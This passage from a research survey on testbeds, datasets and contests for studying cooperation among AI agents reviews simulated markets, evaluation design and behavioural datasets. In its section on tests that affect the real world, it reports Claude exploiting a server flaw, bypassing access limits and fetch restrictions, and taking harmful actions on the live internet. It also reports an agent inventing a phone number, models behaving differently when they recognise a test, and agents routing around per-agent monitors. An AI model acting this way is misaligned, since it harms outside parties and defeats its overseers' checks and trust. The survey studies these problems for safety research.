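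A testbed can meet the third requirement without matching every deployment, as long as its designers can state the limits of the match. The call also excludes "toy systems" such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the proposal has a credible method for extending the results to agents with tools and lasting memory.

These properties are hard to combine. A bigger population leaves less money for each agent, so researchers may have to use weaker models. The live web is more realistic than a copy, but agents can do real damage there, and it changes from week to week, so researchers can't repeat an experiment exactly. The most advanced models are usually available only through their developers, who can change or withdraw them.

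### What a large simulation costs

Suppose 1,000 agents take 200 turns each, and each turn uses 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One run then uses

$$1{,}000 \times 200 \times 5{,}000 = 1 \text{ billion tokens}$$

At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, a run costs $2,000 and 30 runs cost $60,000. Comparing four sets of market rules with 30 runs each would cost $240,000. Having many agents in each run doesn't remove the need for repeats, because the agents influence each other. A run in which the market collapses is one observation of a collapse, whether it has ten agents or a thousand.

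The estimate also assumes that each agent's prompt stays the same length. If an agent instead rereads its full history, and that history grows by 500 tokens a turn, the last turn alone uses 100,000 tokens.

| 1,000 agents, 200 turns each | Tokens per run | One run | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens every turn | 1 billion | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Full history, growing by 500 tokens a turn | 10 billion | $20,100 | $603,000 |

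Summarising the history would save most of this money, but an agent that works from a summary may forget a promise or a betrayal.

### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is one of the closest existing platforms to what the funders describe. It simulates a multi-principal market in which "assistant" agents shop for customers and "service" agents sell for businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives order proposals and pays for one. Agents query the platform for available actions, so researchers can add refunds or reviews later without rewriting existing agents.

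The larger of its two markets has 100 customers and 300 businesses. All of them are synthetic, and they trade either Mexican food or contractors' services. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating, and gets no value from a purchase that lacks any of them. If customer $i$ makes purchase $j$, the customer's utility is

$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the price, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. A customer whose meal costs $10 on average therefore values it at $20. Paying $9 at a suitable restaurant yields a utility of 11, while paying $9 at one without the required outdoor seating yields −9.

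When Bansal and colleagues gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total utility very close to the maximum. Assistants did worse when they had to write their own search queries, though the leading models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Total utility also fell when the first search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

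The likely reason is that agents rarely compared offers. They accepted the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and seldom accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues say this gives the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. But in their results for GPT-4.1 with contractors, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Even a 4.5-fold advantage would encourage businesses to spend money on answering faster instead of improving their service.

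Each condition had only five runs, so the margins of error are nearly two and a half times as wide as they would be with 30. Agents don't learn from earlier purchases, and a business that cheats a customer loses no future trade, so the published experiments can't show whether reputation or repeated dealing would sustain honesty. The main score also leaves out the businesses, so it rises when a customer pays a business less for the same meal.

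### Can small models stand in for large ones?

The joint call suggests reducing the cost by using smaller, distilled models as proxies for frontier agents. A distilled model is trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. If such a model cost $0.10 per million tokens, the 30 runs above would cost $3,000 instead of $60,000.

Small errors in modeling individual agents can add up to a large error in predicting what the group will do. In GovSim's fishing game, five agents who each take 10 tonnes a month from a full lake can continue indefinitely. If the proxies that stand in for them in a simulation take 11 tonnes each, the fishery collapses in the fourth month. Each proxy takes only 10% more than the agent it replaces, but the simulation predicts a collapse that the original agents would avoid.

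A good check would therefore compare whole groups of frontier agents with whole groups of proxies. Researchers could run each group in markets small enough that they can afford both, then change one rule and see whether the two groups respond in the same direction and by a similar amount. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the difference between the groups grows with the market. At full size, researchers could place a few frontier agents among the proxies and see whether the two behave differently.

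Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that the same proxy may work for one question and fail for another.

| Behaviour | Leading models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the first proposal | Strong bias | Strong bias |
| Favouring a position in the search results | Little bias | Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical businesses 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors |
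| Paying businesses that invent awards or reviews | Mostly resisted | GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often paid |

A small model could have revealed the problem with first proposals using little compute, but it would have greatly exaggerated the danger from false advertising. A proxy trained to imitate a frontier model might do better, since none of these models was trained to imitate another. Model size is also only a rough guide, since GPT-4o was vulnerable to manipulation too. The proxy would need to be checked again whenever a new frontier model replaced the one it imitates.

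### Agents in real shops and app stores

Vending-Bench Arena is a more directly competitive simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. Several agents each run a vending machine at the same location, and each agent's score is its own final balance. They can undercut each other or agree to keep prices high, and the score doesn't count the extra money customers would pay under such an agreement.

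Andon Labs and Anthropic have also had Claude run a small office shop with real stock, customers and money. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of an "open-world evaluation", in which an agent takes on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. Evaluators run the task once or a few times, help the agent past incidental obstacles and study its logs closely. However, the shop tests how one agent deals with people, not how agents with different principals deal with each other.

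Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train for any task specified precisely enough to score and because test questions leak into training data. Benchmarks can also understate ability when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA.

In their own experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed only one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of its login details. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for development and submission, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking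 for one, which a pass-or-fail score would not have recorded.

The joint call cites this paper in its request for testbeds, but Kapoor and colleagues accept a loss of reproducibility that the call doesn't. They say that different groups may run similar tests and get results that can't be compared, and that the standardisation that makes benchmarks repeatable also limits their realism.

Most cooperation research is about how often agents cooperate, but open-world evaluations are better suited to discovering new kinds of behaviour than to measuring how common they are. A single success can show what an agent is able to do, but measuring its propensity to cooperate requires observing it over many opportunities. For example, an agent that breaks one agreement in twenty has about a 60% chance of keeping its first ten.

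### Following a familiar story

A simulated cooperation game may predict deployment poorly because its test questions have leaked, or because the model recognises the type of story and acts it out. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports signs of the second problem in a pilot study with 540 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro.

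Groups of four agents drew up to 36 units each from a shared stock in each of eight periods. In one version of the game, each agent also had a reserve of 50 units. Whatever it drew went into the reserve, 20 units came out every period, and an agent whose reserve reached zero was eliminated. To survive, an agent therefore had to draw slightly more per period than

$$\frac{8 \times 20 - 50}{8} = 13.75$$

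Of the 180 agents in this version, 47 were eliminated because they drew too little. The software granted every request in full and always refilled an empty stock, so no agent's choice could affect another's survival. Yet when questioned afterwards, none of the surviving agents said it would take the maximum regardless of what the others did. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were following a familiar script about protecting a shared resource rather than responding to the payoffs.

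Some restraint was reasonable, since the scenario said that an empty stock would eliminate everyone and the agents couldn't know that the stock would never run out. But under the game's rules, four agents drawing 14 units each would all have survived without emptying it. The eliminated agents may have given the story more weight than the rules, or they may have got the arithmetic wrong, and we can't tell from the pilot which explanation is right. To find out, researchers could keep the story and change the payoffs, for example with a fishery whose stock grows faster when agents catch more. Agents that still held back after seeing this happen would probably be following the script.

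Downes and colleagues go further and argue that a model trained to predict text has nothing at stake in a game. They think such models can simulate the spread of opinions or conventions, but not bargaining, punishment or collective action, which depend on agents having interests of their own. They acknowledge that the pilot is weak evidence for this because it contained no conflict of interest. The argument is a stronger objection to simulations of people than to testbeds for AI agents, since the deployed agents will be language models too.

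There is some evidence that simulated agents get important decisions wrong when they do stand in for people. Downes and colleagues cite Chen's *Simulated customers never walk away* (2026), which compared language-model customers with real purchase outcomes. The simulated customers matched the statistics of how people communicate, but not their consequential decisions. In *Cooperate to Compete*, too, people walked away from negotiations more often than AI agents did. A marketplace tested only with simulated customers might therefore appear to close sales more often than it would with real ones.

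### Results that depend on the wording

Small differences in instructions can change a simulation's outcome, as they did in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments. Downes and colleagues used one set of instructions per condition and warn that other prompts might give different results.

Repeating a simulation many times with the same prompt doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the cooperation rate varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation $\sigma_w$, and between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation $\sigma_r$. If researchers use $k$ prompts and run each one $n$ times, the standard error of the average is

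$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}}$$

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points both between prompts and between runs of the same prompt, 30 runs of one prompt give a standard error of 10.2 points. Calculating the error from only the variation between those runs would give 1.8 points, which is much too low. Ten prompts with three runs each reduce the standard error to 3.7 points. Using several prompts also shows whether a difference between two models holds when the prompt is reworded.

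### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured this possible source of error by comparing agents' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. The evaluations were long tasks in which an agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond.

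All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. In a follow-up experiment, telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures whether it finishes the task may ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

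Other evidence suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Since the error can go in either direction, evaluators can't correct for it by adjusting every score by the same amount.

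Evaluation awareness also varies between models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI's models seem to show the opposite trend. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo's figures count only awareness that the models put into words, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be less aware or just less likely to say so. The percentages for the two companies' models measure different things and aren't comparable.

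Starting from real conversations can make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that keeps the openings of de-identified conversations from a recent deployment fixed and simulates how a new model would behave from there. This works less well for negotiation, because the other side's recorded replies no longer apply once the new agent makes a different offer. Researchers would need to simulate the other side as well, and would again have to ask whether the simulation is accurate.

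Hsu and Arnesen's comparison could still be a model for multi-agent testbeds. Researchers could compare how often agents make a particular choice, such as accepting the first offer, in simulation and in deployment. They could then introduce the same rule change in both. If a reputation system raised cooperation from 60% to 80% in the simulation and from 40% to 60% in deployment, the simulation would have overestimated how much agents cooperate but correctly predicted the effect of the reputation system. That may be enough for someone choosing between market rules. No multi-principal testbed appears to have passed such a check yet. One obstacle is that the records of deployed agents belong to many companies.

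### When the model disappears

Another laboratory can't repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. A research group halfway through 30 runs on either model would have had to stop or change the experiment by switching to another model.

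Models with public weights avoid this problem, because anyone can keep a copy, but the best are some months behind the frontier. Researchers could run every experiment on both a frontier model and a fixed open one. If the frontier model became unavailable, other groups could still repeat half of the study and check that they had rebuilt the environment correctly. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing full logs, which let outsiders check the analysis and look for behaviour the original team missed, even if they can't repeat the run.

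### When a test affects the real world

Giving agents access to real websites makes a test more realistic, but it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of incident:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
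- It worked around a restriction to get data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

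A series of more serious cybersecurity incidents earlier in the year arose partly because Claude misjudged whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Mistaking the real internet for a simulation is the reverse of the problem with agents that recognise a test, and it suggests a risk in building more convincing simulations. An agent with long experience of realistic fake websites may reasonably assume that a real one is fake too.

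Better containment can reduce the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

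Containment in a testbed with many agents has to cover the whole group. If an agent without web access can message one that has it, it can ask that agent to act for it, and a monitor that checks each agent separately may miss the connection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 blog post, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, is about group failures. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together. Agents there tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues recommend a separate monitoring agent that reviews actions as they happen, which adds to the cost of every turn.

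Testing agents on copies of websites in a sealed sandbox would be safer than using live sites and let researchers repeat a test exactly. But nobody reads the forms that agents submit in a sandbox, and no real business changes its prices or blocks an agent that misbehaves. Designers have to simulate those reactions too, then check them against how real people and businesses react.

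## Which datasets exist, and which are missing?

An environment sets the rules of a game but contains no evidence about how people or deployed agents play it. Researchers need datasets of real behaviour for that. They use them to train partner agents that imitate people, to find out what score people reach, and to check whether simulated players make the same choices as real people and businesses.

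### People playing games

A small dataset can be enough to train a useful partner for people. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues put Overcooked on a website and recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchen layouts. They used half of the recordings to train a model that predicts a person's next move, then trained an agent to play with that model. In a test with 60 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, this agent scored higher in three layouts than agents trained without human data, and about as high as the best of them in the other two.

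This doesn't prove that the agent had learned something specific to people. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that an erratic partner had simply exposed the agent to more situations. Gessler and colleagues' later success with varied starting states suggests that variety may have mattered more than imitation, but they tested their agents with each other, not with people.

Hanabi has a much larger collection, but most of it is not public. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) gathered 147,621 two- and three-player games from the website hanab.live and released 3,079 of them, about 2%. They used the full collection to build "human proxies", bots that first learn to imitate the recorded players and then improve through self-play, with a penalty for straying from human style. Bots that only imitated people were brittle, scoring zero in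 at least 66% of three-player games, compared with at most 0.34% for the finished proxies.

Outside researchers can't download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and receive one run of 1,000 games over the internet, which stops them from tuning an agent to its test partners. In the first two-player results, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, averaged 21.04 out of 25 with the proxies, while the best method that used the small public sample of games averaged 19.41. The same method averaged 22.59 when given the full collection, but it had the advantage of learning from the same games as the proxies.

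The proxies represent one kind of human player, because everyone in the collection follows the conventions of a single online community. Two-player teams in the collection average 23.09, so a high score with the proxies is poor evidence that an agent could play with a beginner. The proxies' top-ranked move matches the recorded person's move only 63% of the time with two players and about 43% with three, although a turn may have several reasonable moves. Dizdarević and colleagues say the final test of the proxies is to have people play with them.

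Such tests are hard to organise. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes trouble finding enough well-intentioned players and managing anonymous matches between them. The bots in that study had to pause before difficult moves so that their speed wouldn't reveal them as machines.

Diplomacy records add private conversation. Meta trained Cicero on about 40,000 games with dialogue from the site webDiplomacy, containing nearly 13 million messages, but other groups can't simply download them. Dizdarević and colleagues cite Diplomacy research as an example of work that relies on closed data and proprietary partners. Peskov and colleagues' *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) offers a public set of 12 games and about 17,000 messages. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The senders' labels matter because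 a broken promise may have been sincere when the player made it. Fewer than 5% of the messages were lies.

### People negotiating and deliberating

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers divide books, hats and balls in 5,808 short dialogues. Each player had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The records include both players' values, which researchers need to judge a deal. Suppose a ball is worth 8 points to Ann and 2 to Ben, while a hat is worth 2 to Ann and 8 to Ben. Each gets 8 points if Ann takes the ball and Ben takes the hat, but only 2 if they swap. Without the values, both deals look like the same even split. Agents trained on the dialogues learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could "concede" them later. The licence permits only non-commercial use.

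CaSiNo has 1,030 dialogues in which crowdworkers play campers dividing food, water and firewood. Chawla and colleagues released it in 2021 under a licence that allows any use with credit. It also records how satisfied each player was and how much they liked their partner, so researchers can test whether a tactic that wins points damages goodwill. Selfish tactics, such as dismissing the partner's needs, tended to go with lower satisfaction. The dataset contains only single deals between strangers, so it cannot show how a reputation develops.

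*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) recorded how groups reach agreement. Its experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members wrote their opinions privately. A system called the Habermas Machine then drafted many statements meant to win the whole group's support, predicted how each member would rank them and chose a winner by simulated election. Members then rated and ranked a few statements, criticised the winner and ranked revised versions.

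Group members preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants who had been trained and promised a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats professional mediators. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time, which suggests that the criticism helped.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the questions and data are on GitHub, and others have put them to new uses. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses eight sets of about 70 group statements from them to test a measure of ambiguity. Such a measure is also a useful check on cooperation, since a vague statement can win everyone's approval without settling anything.

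In the Habermas Machine data, people speak for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which agents with lasting memories represent individual users. The agents write candidate statements, which a voting rule ranks. Records pairing each agent's vote with its user's own verdict would let researchers measure how faithfully the agents represent their users.

### Language-model agents working together

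A trace is a log of the messages and actions in an agent's run. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,642 traces from seven systems in which several agents work on one task, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem. Six experts read about 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and identified 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. The dataset's page on the sharing site Hugging Face (mcemri, *MAD*) lists its licence as CC BY 4.0, which allows any use with credit.

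About 44% of the labelled failures came from the system's design, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from poor checking of the result. In one case of misalignment, an agent that managed phone data didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor didn't ask, and the login kept failing. The labels also helped to fix systems. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, one of the agents sometimes ended a discussion without the "CEO" agent's agreement. Giving the CEO the last word raised the system's success rate by 9.4%.

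The labels are less reliable for rare failures. When Cemri and colleagues compared o1 with human experts, about one in six of its labels was wrong, and it missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts marked. Withholding information accounts for only 0.85% of the labelled failures, so a few mistakes could change that figure substantially. The traces come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are poor evidence of how often current systems fail.

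Repairing a system or assigning blame also requires knowing which agent made the decisive mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. Schmidt Sciences cites this work in the joint call, which includes a request for tools that trace failures to agents, interactions or chains of delegation.

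Finding rare failures takes many traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into broad categories and 26 specific types. Fifty randomly chosen runs were enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the specific types, and even 2,000 runs found 99.2%. The rarest types included sycophancy and poor information sharing, which matter a great deal for cooperation. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

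$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 39% chance of appearing in a dataset of 500 runs. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Archives of an agent social network

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has produced far more data than any experiment. Agents post in themed communities and reply to each other, and several groups have copied the public data. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes a regularly updated copy released under the MIT licence. *MoltNet* (2026), *Form Without Function* (2026) and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) each describe another collection.

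| Collection | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MoltNet* | First month | 1.04 million | 3.16 million | 3.0 |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January – 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.71 million | 5.1 |
| *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* | 27 January – 14 April | 2.62 million | 1.21 million | 0.5 |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 28 January – 31 July | 3.25 million | 17.75 million | 5.5 |

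The Observatory Archive covers the same period as the *Form Without Function* dataset plus five more weeks, yet it has about 5.5 million fewer comments, so it must be missing most of them. Measuring how often agents answer each other in the Archive would give about a tenth of the rate found in the *Form Without Function* dataset. One likely reason for such gaps is that Moltbook's data service doesn't return all the replies in long threads. *Form Without Function* went back to 7,243 busy posts to recover the missing replies.

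The choice of dates also affects what a Moltbook sample shows. On 11–12 February, agents created about 149,000 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000, so a sample from those days would suggest that agents almost never reply. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, which covers the longest period, finds that most exchanges resemble broadcasts and that back-and-forth conversation is much rarer than among humans on Reddit. If so, Moltbook is a poor source of data on lasting cooperation, despite its size.

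### The missing combination

The most useful records for multi-principal safety would cover long relationships between agents with different principals, including how their dealings turned out. None of these datasets covers all of this.

| Records | Different principals | Long relationships | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked and Hanabi games | No, players share a score | No | Yes |
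| Negotiation dialogues | People acting for themselves | No, one deal | Yes |
| Habermas Machine | People acting for themselves | No, about an hour | Yes, approval ratings |
| Failure traces | No, one team | No, one task | Yes |
| Moltbook | Yes | Yes, up to months | No |

Diplomacy comes closest among the games because players negotiate for hours or days and the winner is known, but the players are people with opposed goals. Simulated markets such as Magentic Marketplace can log what agents do for different principals and how each sale turns out, but we can't tell from those logs whether the simulation resembles deployment. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) describes labelled failures with known causes as "extremely scarce", even within single teams.

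### What a useful log entry contains

Suppose a bakery's agent is buying flour from a supplier's agent. The bakery has offered £170, and the supplier's agent replies. This is what a useful record of that reply might contain, with the outcome added after delivery:

| Field | Example | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal and event | Deal 412, event 7, in reply to event 6 | Do agents answer concessions with concessions? |
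| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 | Do faster sellers win more business? |
| Agent | Agent 17, the same code in every deal | Do agents that break promises lose later deals? |
| Principal | Company 52, the same code for all its agents | Do agents cooperate across companies or only within them? |
| Version | Model, instructions, tools and memory | Did behaviour change because of a new model or new instructions? |
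| Goal and costs | Maximise profit; the flour costs £150 to supply | Did both sides gain? |
| Information | No stock until Monday | Was a false promise a lie or a mistake? |
| Options | Accept, counter, refuse or consult the company | Did the agent choose to cooperate, or have no alternative? |
| Action | Asks for £180 and promises delivery on Friday | What did the agent do? |
| Human role | Nobody at the company approved the message | Did the agent or a person make the decision? |
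| Outcome | Bakery pays £180; flour arrives on Monday | Did the agent keep its promise? |

Assume the bakery's own entry values the flour at £200. If the log stops when the two agents agree, the bakery appears to gain £20 and the supplier £30. But if the late delivery costs the bakery £40 in lost sales, the bakery ends up £20 worse off. A score based on agreements would still count this deal as a success for both sides. The information field shows that the supplier's agent could see the supplier had no stock when it promised delivery on Friday. Without that field, a researcher couldn't rule out bad luck as the reason for the delay.

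If a dataset doesn't record which principal each agent acts for, its overall results can be misleading. Suppose it contains 100 deals, 60 between agents of the same company and 40 between agents of different companies. If agents keep 95% of their agreements within a company and 50% between companies, the overall rate is 77%. Without knowing the principals, researchers can't tell that agents break half of their agreements with agents of other companies.

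The Moltbook records contain only a few of these fields. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) lists the fields its copy stores for each post, including the text, author, community, time and votes. Each comment also has a link to the one it answers. This is enough to reconstruct a conversation, but the post and comment records don't include which model wrote the text, what its owner told it to do or whether the exchange led to anything.

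### Why so few records are public

Ownership is probably the biggest obstacle. The supplier's log reveals its costs, so publishing it would show every customer how far the price could be bargained down. Each company also holds only its own half of the record, so releasing a complete one requires both to agree. Even public platforms can restrict access. Ting (2026) planned to collect 10,000 posts for *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* but collected only 3,050, mainly because the platform limits how fast data can be retrieved.

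The Hanabi challenge suggests a way around this. Its designers keep most of the data private but let others test agents against partners trained on it. Companies could similarly let researchers submit an analysis to a neutral host that holds both halves of each log and returns only totals. Researchers couldn't check individual records, so the host would need to be trustworthy, but they could learn how often agents keep their promises. This could be one of the methods that the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners want to fund for using deployment data to design testbeds and check their external validity.

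Datasets of AI agents' posts and conversations can expose personal information about people. *MoltNet*, for example, includes information about the owners' accounts on the social network X. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) argues that the Observatory Archive poses minimal risk because AI agents wrote all the posts and no personal data was collected. But an agent may repeat what its owner has told it, so its posts can still contain someone's address or medical history. One owner's consent to share a conversation also doesn't cover the other agent's owner.

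Deleting all information about owners would protect them, but then nobody could tell which agents share an owner. Replacing each owner's name with a random code keeps that link, though a distinctive message might still identify the owner. The safest option is to withhold the records, as O'Neill and colleagues plan to do for games involving people.

A stable identity is also hard to define for an agent. When an owner replaces the model behind an account, a log that records only account names shows what looks like one agent changing its character. Ten accounts that one owner runs to praise each other look like ten agents cooperating. Schmidt Sciences asks for identity schemes that still work when someone copies, modifies or merges agents. A simple start for researchers would be to give separate codes to the principal, the account and each version of the agent.

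Each project stores different data. The MAST page describes records with a system, a model, a task, a link to the raw trace and failure labels, while Moltbook collections store posts and comments. Anyone comparing the two has to write a converter, and some fields will have no counterpart. The joint call includes requests for methods of logging information across many agents and for infrastructure that lets testbeds work together.

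Complete standardisation may be a mistake, though. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that each agent system needs a vocabulary of failures drawn from its own traces, because a general list doesn't account for the system's tools, roles or subject. On one benchmark, a vocabulary produced this way matched experts' labels better than the benchmark's own hand-made one. This is a good argument against a universal list of failures, but projects could still use a common format to record basic facts such as who acted, when, for whom and with what result.

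## What do public contests add?

A public contest turns an environment that each laboratory used in its own way into a benchmark. The organisers set a deadline and a prize, choose the games, fix the scoring, publish some scenarios for practice and hide the rest until entries close. The Hanabi challenge similarly keeps its test partners on its designers' server so that nobody can tune an agent to them. A contest also brings in agents from many outside teams that want to win. These agents are likely to vary more than training runs of a single algorithm, and their designers have a reason to look for flaws in the scoring.

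### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known contests of this kind around 1980. Entrants submitted programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and the one with the highest average score won. Tit for tat won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod then published an analysis and invited new entries, and tit for tat won again in a field of 63.

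Tit for tat's success depended partly on luck and on which other programs entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and reran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%. When the software flipped 1% of moves at random, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit for tat finished lower. Such errors hurt tit for tat because, after one accidental defection, two copies of it take turns punishing each other. In a larger contest of 272 programs, with no random errors, the best original entry came 16th.

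The scoring rule also affected which program won. Tit for tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after its partner has. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found that it came first in Axelrod's first tournament by points but last by matches won. They also calculated that if the programs had started in three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final, tit for tat would have won in only 11% of all possible groupings and the original runner-up in 30%. Still, points were the better choice for studying cooperation, because counting wins would reward a program for doing better than its partner even if both did badly.

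### The Melting Pot contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $134,175 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a contest at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. The foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* calls an agent cooperatively intelligent if it can reach its own goals while benefiting the whole group, in many environments and with many kinds of partner.

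*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the four games, all from DeepMind's Melting Pot suite. Two were the river-cleaning game Clean Up and the berry-planting game. The third was a Prisoner's Dilemma arena, where eight players gather tokens that determine whether they cooperate or defect when they play against someone they meet. The fourth was Territory, where nine players claim walls and can permanently eliminate each other.

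Teams developed their agents with 22 public scenarios. For ten days they could also get scores on 12 hidden scenarios and adjust their agents. The final ranking used 51 hidden scenarios, including those 12, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test. Each team's score was the average reward of its own agents, rescaled so that 1 matched the organisers' best baseline. Of the 23 teams in the final evaluation, eight scored above 1.

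The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents. In Territory, its agents began with a fixed routine of turning and firing a beam. They took any neighbour that didn't perform the routine to be an outsider, then tried to attack it and take its walls. In Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall, and the two nearest the river went to clean it. They switched to picking apples when they saw enough other players in the water.

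Another leading team also looked for ways to tell its own agents from outsiders. In the berry game, its agents were supposed to mark themselves with an unpopular colour, but the team confused two colour codes and found the mistake only on the last day.

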